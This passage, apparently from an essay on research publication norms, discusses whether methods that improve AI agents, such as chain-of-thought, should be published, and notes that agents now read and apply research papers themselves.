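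The table is less useful for judging a new idea, because a method can move from one row to another, as chain-of-thought did when it became part of training recipes. Before publishing a method that improves agents, researchers could ask whether a company could score the results automatically and train a model to do what the method does. If so, the method may matter far more than its first results suggest. The record gives little reason to keep minor scaffold changes secret.

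There is no comparable record of the work that safety researchers chose not to publish. Some of it may have been as important as chain-of-thought, and withholding it may have slowed the development of agents. Or rivals may have found the same ideas within weeks. We can't tell which happened by studying only the published methods.

The past may also be a poor guide because agents now read the literature themselves, as one did in the scaffold experiment by Lin and colleagues. In 2023, people took weeks or months to read a paper, build its method and test it. If agents can do this for thousands of papers at once, even obscure papers could have effects they never had when an engineer had to notice them first.
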